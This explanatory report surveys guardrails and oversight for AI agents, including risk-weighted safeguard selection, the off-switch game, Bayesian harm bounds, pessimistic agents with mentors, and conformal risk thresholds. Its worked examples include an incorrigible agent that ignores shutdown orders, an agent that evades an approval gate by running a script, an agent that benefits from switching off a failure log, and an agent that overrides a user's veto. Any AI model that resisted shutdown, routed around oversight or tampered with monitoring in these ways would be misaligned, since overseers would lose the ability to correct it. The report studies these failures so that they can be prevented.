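In ToolSandbox, the guard blocked no safe actions and allowed no harmful ones. Running every check still allowed some harmful actions, because that method did not account for the risk that remained after an unreliable check. The guard also had a lower average cost than a version that chose all its checks in advance, which averaged 1.84. In development tests, the guard allowed all safe actions when it looked for pairs of checks, but only 17% when it did not.

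The AppWorld results are less impressive. The guard more than halved the share of cases with a harmful action, but it also blocked about 29% of safe actions, and agents completed fewer tasks with it. There were only 100 tasks, so small differences between methods mean little.

The zero for ToolSandbox also excludes errors the guard isn't designed to catch, such as misunderstanding the user. With these included, 7.0% of runs did some harm. The guard can protect only the facts it lists. When Wang and colleagues gave it actions from an unfamiliar subject area, it missed some of the facts the actions relied on and allowed a harmful action in 15.2% of cases.

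Another experiment varied the size of the loss while keeping the action and the evidence the same. The guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. At the high level, it allowed no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the size of the loss allowed them in 64.2% of cases. At the medium level, both versions allowed them in 64.2% of cases. The guard had calculated that those errors were not worth preventing, so a company that understates its losses would get little protection from it.

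### Choosing among several safeguards

Checking a fact is only one precaution. The agent could also try the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage, or get a person's approval. CASEL, the layer that Zhang and colleagues place between an agent and its tools, picks the option *m* with the lowest total cost:

J(m) = γₘ · p · c + λ · k(m) + μ · q(m)

The first term is the expected harm, *p* · *c*, multiplied by the fraction γₘ of errors that the safeguard fails to stop. The other terms are the computation *k* that the safeguard requires and the burden *q* that it places on people, weighted by λ and μ respectively. The available options depend on whether the agent can undo the action. A sandbox suits changes that the agent can undo or rehearse, and human approval is reserved for serious actions that it can't undo.

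The simulation assumes that a check lets 42% of errors through, a sandbox 15% and approval 4%. The table applies the formula to the search and the transfer from the first section and to a reversible edit. Each action has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the weights are 0.02 for computing and 0.015 for the burden on people.

| Action | Consequence if wrong | Run directly | Check | Sandbox | Approval |
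|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Reversible edit | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | – |
| Irreversible transfer | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | 0.06 |

CASEL would run the search, try the edit in a sandbox and ask a person about the transfer.

In the simulation from the first section, CASEL cut the share of runs with a seriously harmful mistake to 7.02%, from 14.75% for the rule that ranks actions by their chance of error. The simple product *p* · *c* did about as well, at 5.82%, but Zhang and colleagues found that it sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL. In a run of 20 actions, CASEL's more elaborate formula would therefore interrupt people roughly 1.7 times instead of 2.5, without reducing harm any further.

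Choosing safeguards by reversibility made a large difference. When CASEL could only run checks, the share of harmful runs rose to 15.53%. A cumulative risk budget, which adds up the expected harm of actions in a run and restricts further risks once the total reaches a limit, also raised the share, to 11.82%. It reached its limit early and then applied extra scrutiny to low-risk actions late in the run. There was little reason to do so, because an action's expected harm does not depend on how much risk the agent has already taken.

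These simulated results depend heavily on the assumed effectiveness of the safeguards. If every safeguard were half as effective as assumed, 21.0% of runs with CASEL would contain a serious mistake, against 24.3% with the rule based on error probability alone. CASEL would still do better, but most of its advantage would disappear. Nobody has yet measured how effective the safeguards in this system really are.

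One variation of the simulation left out part of what the user wanted in 10% of actions. A check could not help with these actions, because the tool call was valid but wasn't what the user meant. Letting CASEL ask a clarifying question reduced harmful runs from 19.1% to 8.4%.

### The off-switch game

Asking a person is most useful when the person knows something the agent can't look up, such as what they want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine gains by leaving a decision to someone else. They were concerned that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. They asked whether making the machine uncertain about the objective would remove that reason.

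In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and letting the person either permit it or switch the robot off. A person who judges perfectly permits the action exactly when U is at least 0, so deferring always yields the larger of U and 0. It follows that

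E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the robot's own best choice. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. The person acts as a check that is always correct and uses no time or other resources. If the robot is certain of U, deferring gains nothing because the check can't change the decision.

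Neth illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

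This result depends on a perfect judge and a free question, and critics have challenged both assumptions.

### When people make mistakes

Suppose Rob is more confident and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so there is little to gain. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

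As Neth shows, this falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might mishear the question, misjudge the hotel or not say what she really wants, so an error rate of 1.2% is plausible. With Rob's original, wider range of −40 to 60, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, and asking remains worthwhile until she is wrong about 31% of the time. A confident agent therefore has less reason to ask, which is a problem if it is overconfident.

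Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also modelled a person whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. For a normally distributed belief about U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person permits an action worth U, and π′(U) measures how quickly that probability rises with U. P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the person's answers track U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

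A robot might instead listen to the answer and then decide for itself. By Good's theorem, this can't make it worse off in expectation, judged by its own beliefs. But if Rob is confident and Alice is wrong 2% of the time, Rob will book the hotel even after she says no, which makes her veto pointless.

People disagree about whether that is a flaw. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what the person wants can do better than one that follows orders literally. Neth replies that this depends on the robot starting with sensible beliefs about people's preferences. The game originally appealed because designers would not have to specify those preferences correctly, but specifying the right starting beliefs may be just as hard. Milli and colleagues also find that a robot with a wrong model of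 the person performs worse, and they suggest that robots should lean toward obedience. That seems the safer default for an irreversible action, because a mistaken refusal usually causes only a delay, while a mistaken override may destroy the data.

### The price of a question and the facts behind an answer

Asking takes a person's time. In the hotel example with the confident Rob, a question is not worth asking if it inconveniences Alice by more than 0.5, even when she never makes a mistake. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, describes a household robot that requests permission before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. The robot would rarely do anything unwelcome, but it would be too tiresome to use.

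An agent could ask less often, and burden people less overall, by requesting approval for a whole plan. According to the post, people find long plans harder to judge, so their answers are likely to contain more mistakes. A coding agent might reasonably ask for approval of the plan once, then again only before irreversible steps.

The post also shows that a yes or no answer can be too limited when the agent has more than one task. Suppose an agent has 100 rounds in which to act, and one of its two actions is harmful and the other is useful. If the person answers the harmful proposal with "switch off", the agent can expect to do better by staying on and proposing the other action. Adding a third answer, "wait", lets the person reject one action without ending the work and reserve "switch off" for ending it.

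A person may also lack facts that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely.

| Computer | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
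|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks "Shall I run it?" without saying which code it has, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, since the average result of running it is −1, and a user on version 2.0 should agree, since the average is +2. Always asking therefore gives an average result of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent asks only about code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst result of running that code is only −1. Even with a perfectly rational user and no penalty for asking, it can be best for the agent to act alone sometimes.

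A more informative question is even better. If the agent says which version the code is for, the user can agree exactly when it matches their own, which is worth (3 + 5)/4, or 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it loses nothing by leaving the decision to the person. But in some of their examples, giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, makes it optimal for the agent to defer less often.

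An agent can also lose out to other agents while it waits for an answer. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond examine whether agents that would each defer to a person when alone still do so together. If each expects the other to act first and gain an advantage, each has a reason not to wait.

### When the agent has the wrong model of the person

An agent can also ask, get a correct answer and misinterpret it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the agent calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 instead.

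An instruction to shut down gives this agent information about θ, but the agent ignores the instruction because it rates the risky action above shutting down for both values of θ. In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5. The agent can gain at most 2 in any other case, so people would do better not to use it, even with an off switch.

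Carey then considers an agent whose program forces it to obey a shutdown instruction, whatever it calculates. The person can now stop it when it is faulty and let it take the safe action otherwise, which is worth 0.9 on average. A software agent's harness can enforce the same rule by refusing to execute a call that a person has rejected. The protection fails if the agent has another way to get the same result. In another version of the example, the faulty agent can take a route on which nobody has the chance to stop it, and it does. A harness that requires approval for one delete command would have the same weakness if the agent could erase the folder with a script.

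## Bounding the chance of harm when the right model is unknown

A harness can block any action whose estimated chance of harm is too high. But the estimate comes from a world model, and several models may fit everything the agent has observed. Even if the agent can't tell which one is right, it can try to calculate a figure that the true chance of harm is unlikely to exceed.

### How an average can hide a danger

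Suppose the database agent is again deciding whether to drop the fax number column, and harm means that at least one program fails that night. Three models fit the evidence so far. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Unused: no program reads the column, but programs fail on 1% of nights anyway | 0.90 | 0.01 |
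| Reports: a reporting program reads it on some nights | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Billing: the billing program reads it on most nights | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the models' probabilities, is

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.051

If the company's limit is 10%, the agent drops the column, as it would if all three models predicted 5.1%. The two cases differ in the risk of many failures. Suppose the agent drops 100 such columns and the same model is correct for all of them. If all three models predicted 5.1%, about five drops would cause a failure. Here the expected number of failures is 1 with probability 0.90, 30 with probability 0.08, and 90 with probability 0.02.

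In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider several models that fit the data equally well, one of which is right, though we don't know which. Averaging their predictions can underestimate the chance of harm if the right model is in the minority that expects it. Using the highest prediction avoids this, because the right model is among them and the true chance of harm can't be higher. In practice, models are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight each by its posterior, the probability Bayes' rule gives it given the data.

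Hill and the Bayesians would disagree about which figure to use. If the three probabilities are accurate, 0.051 is the right figure for calculating expected loss. But a company may want a limit that holds for its own database, whichever model is correct. Hill leaves people to choose the set of probabilities, whereas Bengio and colleagues give a rule for choosing which theories to include.

### Which theories to include

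The agent can't take the worst prediction of every conceivable theory, because some theory predicts disaster for any action. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep the theory in position *n* if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for all theories down to and including that position:

P(τₙ | data) ≥ α · Σₘ≤ₙ P(τₘ | data)

The bound is the highest chance of harm that any of the kept theories predicts.

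The Unused model always passes. With α = 0.05, the threshold for the Reports model is 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049. Its posterior is 0.08, so it stays. The threshold for the Billing model is 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.05. Its posterior is only 0.02, so it is excluded, and the bound is 0.30. With α = 0.01, the Billing threshold falls to 0.01, so that model stays and the bound rises to 0.90. Both bounds exceed a 10% limit, so either would block the drop.

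The bound can also help the agent choose what to check. The bound of 0.90 comes entirely from the Billing model, so the agent could check that model by reading the billing program's code. If the code rules the model out, the bound falls to 0.30, while the average falls only from 0.051 to 0.034.

### Why the bound holds

An agent's observations depend on one another because its actions affect what it sees next. The proof for this case uses W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. W does not rise on average as long as the true theory generates the data.

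For example, suppose a coin has a 0.5 probability of heads under the true theory and 0.9 under a rival, and the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each, so W = 2. Heads lowers the true theory's posterior to 0.36 and raises W to 2.8. Tails raises the posterior to 0.83 and lowers W to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely under the true theory, so the average of W is still 2.

A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this using a share price. If the probability were higher, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting for its price to multiply by 1/δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the designer sets α below that level, the true theory always passes the test, because the sum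 on the right-hand side can't exceed 1. The highest prediction among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true chance of harm.

This guarantee covers every action at every moment simultaneously while the agent runs. If the agent gave each of the three models a prior of 1/3, the bound holds with a probability of about 85% for α = 0.05 and about 97% for α = 0.01.

Bengio and colleagues also give a cruder bound that doesn't exclude any theories. It is the highest product of any one theory's posterior and its predicted chance of harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. With δ = 0.05, the bound for the fax column is 0.024 / 0.0167, or 1.44, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

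A simpler rule works if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, such as randomly selected records of past changes. The posterior probability of the true theory then approaches 1, and after some number of observations that theory remains the most probable. From that point, the agent can multiply each theory's posterior by the chance of harm it predicts, select the theory with the highest product, and use that theory's predicted chance of harm as its bound. The bound holds because a theory with a lower posterior than the true one can have a higher product only if it predicts a higher chance of harm.

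The products for the three models are 0.009, 0.024 and 0.018, so the agent would use the Reports model and get a bound of 0.30. But the proof doesn't give the number of observations needed for the bound to hold. If the Billing model is true, the agent hasn't reached that number, and the real chance of harm is three times the bound.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine, or bandit, with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise an arm's average payout. The agent sees the features and learns about the list from the payouts. If a payout exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Profit conflicts with safety because arms that pay more are more likely to set off an explosion.

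An episode lasts at most 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated chance of explosion is above a limit C, and the episode ends if it blocks all ten. Results are averages over 10,000 episodes. One guardrail, included for comparison, uses the true probabilities, which a real agent wouldn't know.

| Estimate used by the guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | Near zero at low limits, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
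| Average over theories | Zero at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Bound for dependent data, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths reduce it |
| Bound for dependent data, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
| Bound for independent data | Few | Low |

With intermediate values of α, the bound for dependent data performed much like the average. It sometimes led to more deaths and less reward, and sometimes to fewer deaths and more reward.

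The hidden list has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α that small, the guardrail blocks nearly everything. Larger values leave the agent free to act, but the theorem then guarantees little or nothing. At these larger values, the bound held far more often in practice than the theorem required, though mostly for arms that weren't very dangerous. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger when α was large.

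The deaths at C = 0.1 have a simpler cause. If every step carries a 10% chance of explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Even if the agent's estimates are perfect, the limit on each action's risk has to depend on how many actions the agent will perform.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The program that estimates harm could itself be dangerous if it consistently underestimated the risk of one harmful plan. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose making this unlikely by training a network, the Predictor, to approximate the posterior on a fixed dataset. Training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions, so it would have no incentive to steer events.

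This design uses the average over theories instead of the highest prediction. The guardrail compares the chance of harm if it releases a prediction with the chance if it withholds it, and the same comparison can apply to an agent's actions. It measures the difference in log-odds:

increase = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold)

For the fax column, the average probability of harm is 0.051 with the drop and 0.01 without it, so the drop multiplies the odds of harm by about 5.3. A guardrail that blocks any action that doubles the odds would block it. Comparing the two avoids blaming the agent for failures that would have happened anyway, but it assumes that keeping the column is safe, which is false if the disk is about to fill up.

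A limit on the increase in log-odds is also stricter for rare harms than for common ones. A guardrail that allows anything less than a tenfold increase in the odds of harm would let the agent raise the probability from 50% to 90%, a ninefold increase in odds, but would block an increase from one in a million to twenty in a million. A designer who cares about expected loss would also want to look at the absolute increase in probability.

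The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the training process. It defines a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. At any point in training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

Before training begins, some share of the Predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply any of them. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

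Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot can seriously harm its users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 people. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the calculation only illustrates the scale. Nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, so the bound provides a framework for an argument but can't yet be given a numerical value.

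The argument also leaves out honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. One such mistake is enough to make an agent drop a column that billing needs. The Predictor would be safe relative to its data, but the data may not contain enough evidence of the danger. The older bound is therefore still relevant to an agent that has three plausible models and is considering one irreversible action.

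### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A guardrail can only block what the agent proposes. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) instead describes an agent that chooses its actions cautiously. The agent adds world models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds a fraction β. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any model in the set, and chooses the plan for which this value is highest.

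Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and dropping the fax column has a reward of 0.9 under the Unused model, 0.6 under Reports and 0.1 under Billing. Leaving it alone has a reward of 0.5 under all three. With β = 0.95, the set contains the Unused and Reports models, which together have a posterior of 0.98. The worst case for dropping the column is then 0.6, which is better than 0.5, so the agent drops it. With β = 0.99, the set also includes Billing, the worst case falls to 0.1, and the agent leaves the column alone.

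Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it might never learn that a useful action was safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

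Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's plans eventually do at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance of the agent deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. Both results hold in the limit, and they don't specify how long the agent takes to get there.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

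### Failures that nobody could define

The main safety result is what Cohen and Hutter call the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. Let E be any event that has not yet happened, such as the company's backups becoming unreadable. Then

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w

Here *w* is the prior probability of a world model that the proof constructs from the true one. The constructed model matches the true model exactly until E happens, then predicts a reward of zero forever.

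Until E happens, the two models give the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The constructed model is therefore very likely to remain in the agent's set if β is close enough to 1. While it remains, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either prefers another plan or lets the mentor choose.

The designers never have to describe E. They choose a class of events by how much computing it takes to check whether an event has happened, and include every world model within a matching limit. The collection then contains a constructed model for each event in the class, including one that predicts zero reward after the backups become unreadable, even if no designer thought about backups. The theorem also covers damage that nobody could recognise at the time.

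Choosing β is hard because the value needed depends on *w*. If *w* is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999. Events that take a long program to describe would usually have a much smaller *w* and need a β even closer to 1. Designers can't calculate *w* for a failure they can't describe, so they can't tell whether their chosen β covers it.

The agent also can't distinguish harmful events from harmless ones when they would be happening for the first time. The collection contains a constructed model for the first time the agent renames a table, just as it does for the first time it destroys one, so a very pessimistic agent would leave both actions to the mentor. If the mentor ever drops a column that the billing system reads, and some reward follows, the evidence rules out the constructed model for that event. The theorem then gives no protection against the agent doing the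 same thing.

### Thresholds from past cases

Conformal risk control needs only a risk score for each action and a set of past actions labeled as harmful or harmless, so it works without a world model. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model called the Guardian takes the user's goal, the screen and the proposed action as input and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise, another model recommends asking the user to confirm, telling the agent to reconsider, or stopping.

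The designer chooses a harm budget *b*, and the program finds the highest threshold τ for which

(k(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ b

Here *n* is the number of past cases and k(τ) is the number of harmful ones that the threshold would have let through. The numerator includes an extra 1, as if the next action were harmful and got through. With 999 cases and a budget of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful actions. With fewer than 99 cases, no threshold meets a 1% budget, because 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds it.

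The threshold guarantees that, on average, the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and executed will not exceed *b*. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the new case could equally well have appeared anywhere among the old ones. The Guardian's scores don't have to be calibrated. If they separate harmful from harmless actions poorly, the threshold will be lower and block more harmless actions, but the guarantee will still hold.

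The budget limits the average number of harmful actions per step, so a 1% budget permits an average of one harmful action every two 50-step tasks. CORA also counts all harmful actions equally, so an unwanted change to a setting uses as much of the budget as an unwanted bank transfer. The Bayesian bounds apply to each action separately, which allows a stricter limit for the transfer.

On 1,075 held-out steps with a budget of 5%, the rule chose a threshold of 0.952. It let 89.95% of the steps run, with a harm rate (harmful steps that ran, as a share of all steps) of 2.42%. A fixed threshold of 0.5 let 85.77% run, with a harm rate of 0.56%. The conformal threshold therefore let 45 more steps run, 20 of them harmful. Feng and colleagues count the higher coverage as an advantage, but whether 25 more harmless steps are worth 20 more harmful ones depends on the losses from blocking the former and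 running the latter. The rule doesn't take those losses into account; it only keeps the harm rate within the budget.

The CORA paper also introduces Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful tasks and 150 ordinary ones. The harmful tasks include requests to steal private data, malicious pop-ups, and purchase screens where one tap spends money. The table compares CORA with AutoGLM, the phone agent that CORA supervises.

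| Tasks | Agent | Steps that ran | Harmful steps that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | AutoGLM alone | 44.4% | 3.58% |
| Harmful only | With CORA | 79.8% | 4.37% |
| Equal mix | AutoGLM alone | 72.2% | 1.79% |
| Equal mix | With CORA | 89.7% | 2.19% |

Feng and colleagues use "goal achievement" to mean the share of steps that ran, although a step can run without helping the user. On this benchmark, the agent was more active and caused slightly more harm with CORA than without it. Even on the harmful tasks, AutoGLM would have met a 5% budget without a guard.

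Some of the reported figures also conflict. For GPT-5, the harm rate is 0.34% among executed steps but 0.40% among all steps. By the paper's definitions, the rate among all steps can't be higher, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

CORA had mixed results in two other tests. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, it caught 76% of the unsafe cases, compared with 44% for AutoGLM, but it also raised false alarms on 54% of the safe cases, compared with 26% for AutoGLM. On 20 ordinary phone tasks, the agent completed eight with CORA and six without it. Feng and colleagues suggest that being told to reconsider helped the agent recover from mistaken taps, but a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

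### Is the true model in the class?

Both Bayesian guarantees require the agent to give the true model some prior probability. If none of its models is right, the bound can be too low however carefully the agent calculates it. Cohen and Hutter address this with a class of models that can include every model a computer could simulate, even those whose rules change over time. The 2026 paper on the Predictor similarly allows causal models of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics or code.

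A larger class of models is more likely to contain the true one but leaves less prior probability for it. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit in a model's description, and the true model takes 100 bits. Its prior is then about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 4 × 10⁻³². With α that small, the agent would have to take seriously almost any model that the evidence hadn't ruled out, including some that predict disaster from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

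To give the agent a better prior, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take all the early actions while the agent watches, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If the true model's share rises to 0.5, α only has to be below 0.025. But the agent doesn't know which model is true, so it can't confirm that the share is that high.

Nobody can compute an exact posterior over such a large class. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is practical only for very simple classes and present it as a guide for approximations. Bengio and colleagues propose training networks to estimate the posterior and to search quickly for cautious theories. They expect the set of kept theories to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

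The optimizer's curse also applies when a neural network approximates the bound, since an agent that searches many options is likely to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates. A theorem about the exact bound doesn't limit the network's errors.

### When the records miss the harm

All of these methods learn about harm from records, which may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether they count harm that has occurred or harm that the system has recorded. As long as recording works, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If recording fails, the data favour the theory about records, because the agent sees only what the system recorded.

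Suppose a monitoring program logs every billing failure, and the agent is considering a change that would switch the log off. Under the theory about records, which counts only logged failures as harm, the change reduces harm because no more failures will be logged. With a small enough α, the agent's set is very likely to contain both this theory and the theory about real harm until recording first fails. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the log as harmful, the bound will be high and the guardrail can block the change. After recording has failed, the guardrail may no longer block such changes.

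Conformal risk control depends on the labels even more directly. If labellers miss half of the harmful actions, regardless of score, a 1% budget permits a true harm rate of about 2%. Phone-Harm's labels are based only on what was visible when the agent proposed the action, not on later results, so the Guardian doesn't learn from information it won't have at runtime. But an action that looks routine and causes a failure the next morning, as dropping the fax column might, would probably be labelled harmless. When the researchers test agents, they use an automated judge that applies the same standard and that they checked against human labels.

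### When new cases differ from old ones

Phone apps change often, and a user may install one that the calibration cases didn't include, so exchangeability can fail. Feng and colleagues propose weighting each past case according to how common its type is in actual use. If payment apps make up 5% of the calibration cases but 20% of a user's activity, each payment case gets a weight of four. This corrects for a different mix of familiar apps but not for a new app, which has no past cases to reweight.

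Steps within a task are also related. If the agent opens a conversation with the wrong person, its next several actions may all be harmful, so 1,000 steps from 20 tasks contain much less evidence than 1,000 separate cases. Feng and colleagues keep blocks of related steps together when they divide the data. The guard also changes which cases arise, because when it prompts the agent to reconsider, the agent reaches screens and proposes actions that might never have come up when the researchers collected the data.

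The Bayesian bound for dependent data doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones. A theory can include the prediction that billing will start to read the fax column in January. If that theory is true and has a high enough prior, it stays in the agent's set through December, even though nothing has confirmed the change yet. A conformal threshold set in December would not account for the change. The Bayesian protection again depends on the true theory being in the class.

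## Failures that the agent was not designed to foresee

A bound on the chance of harm covers only harms that at least one of the agent's models can represent. Designers can't list every failure either, but an agent can sometimes find one that they left out.

Suppose the database agent's world model has a variable for every program and for every column that each program reads. Nobody on the design team thought about payroll, but the model can still represent "payroll fails because the fax column is gone", and a thorough simulation could find that failure. The agent can also rule out a failure that its model can represent. If the documentation says that billing doesn't read the column, and the agent treats the documentation as certain, it assigns a billing failure a probability of zero. The model has no variable for the four-minute lock on the customer table, so it can't represent that failure.

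| Failure after the drop | Can the model express it? | Its probability | What the agent lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll fails | Yes | Above zero | Time to search for it |
| Billing fails, contrary to the documentation | Yes | Zero | Doubt about the documentation |
| The customer table locks | No | None | A variable for locks |

A large language model can describe nearly any failure, including a table lock. But if an agent asks the model for the five most likely results of a command and considers only those, it gives every other result a probability of zero.

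### No list of preconditions is complete

A designer cannot prevent surprises by listing everything an action needs in order to work, a difficulty known as the qualification problem. John McCarthy illustrates it in *Circumscription* with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

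Dropping a database column also depends on too many conditions for an agent to verify them all before acting. For example, the column must exist, and the agent must have permission to drop it. The disk needs room for a log entry, no backup can be locking the table, and the administrators must not have frozen all changes for the end of the quarter.

McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a rule for jumping to conclusions. The designer writes that a drop succeeds unless something prevents it. The agent then assumes there are no obstacles except those implied by the facts it has. If it learns that a backup is running, it no longer concludes that the drop will succeed. The agent can act on incomplete knowledge, but its conclusion is right only if it has taken all the relevant facts into account. McCarthy suggests that a cautious program could look for more facts before carrying out its plan.

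McCarthy's reply to people who proposed probabilities as an alternative still applies to agents that calculate expected loss. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat. People solving it settle on the normal interpretation first, and usually never set up a sample space in which there might be a bridge nearby or a sea monster might swallow the boat. Likewise, something has to produce an agent's list of outcomes before the agent can weigh them.

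### Effects that follow from other effects

An action's effects are as hard to list as its preconditions. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) defines the ramification problem as the difficulty of handling indirect effects, which are not stated in any action's description but follow from general laws that connect parts of the world.

*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a way to leave indirect effects out of action descriptions. The method stores general rules separately, and after each action a reasoning program uses them to work out what else must have changed. For the database, the rules might include "a program works only while every column it reads exists" and "the online shop works only while billing works". The description of dropping a column needs to mention only the missing column. If billing reads that column, the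 reasoning program can conclude that billing and the shop have stopped.

The same method can reveal a missing precondition. Suppose that, under one rule, a retired server can't process payments, and the agent marks a server as retired while it is still processing them. The method detects that the new state contradicts the rule and doesn't silently repair it, so the agent has a reason to reject the action. The method depends on someone having written the right rules and facts. The reasoner would miss the billing failure if the company's records didn't show that billing uses the column.

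Language models make similar mistakes. In *ProRAC* (2025), language models update a description of the world one action at a time. When an action affected several objects, the models sometimes updated only some of them. They also failed to notice that an action's preconditions already held, or invented preconditions and wrongly treated a possible action as impossible. The best performer, DeepSeek-V3, is now an old model, so current error rates may be lower.

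### Why a bigger model does not close the gap

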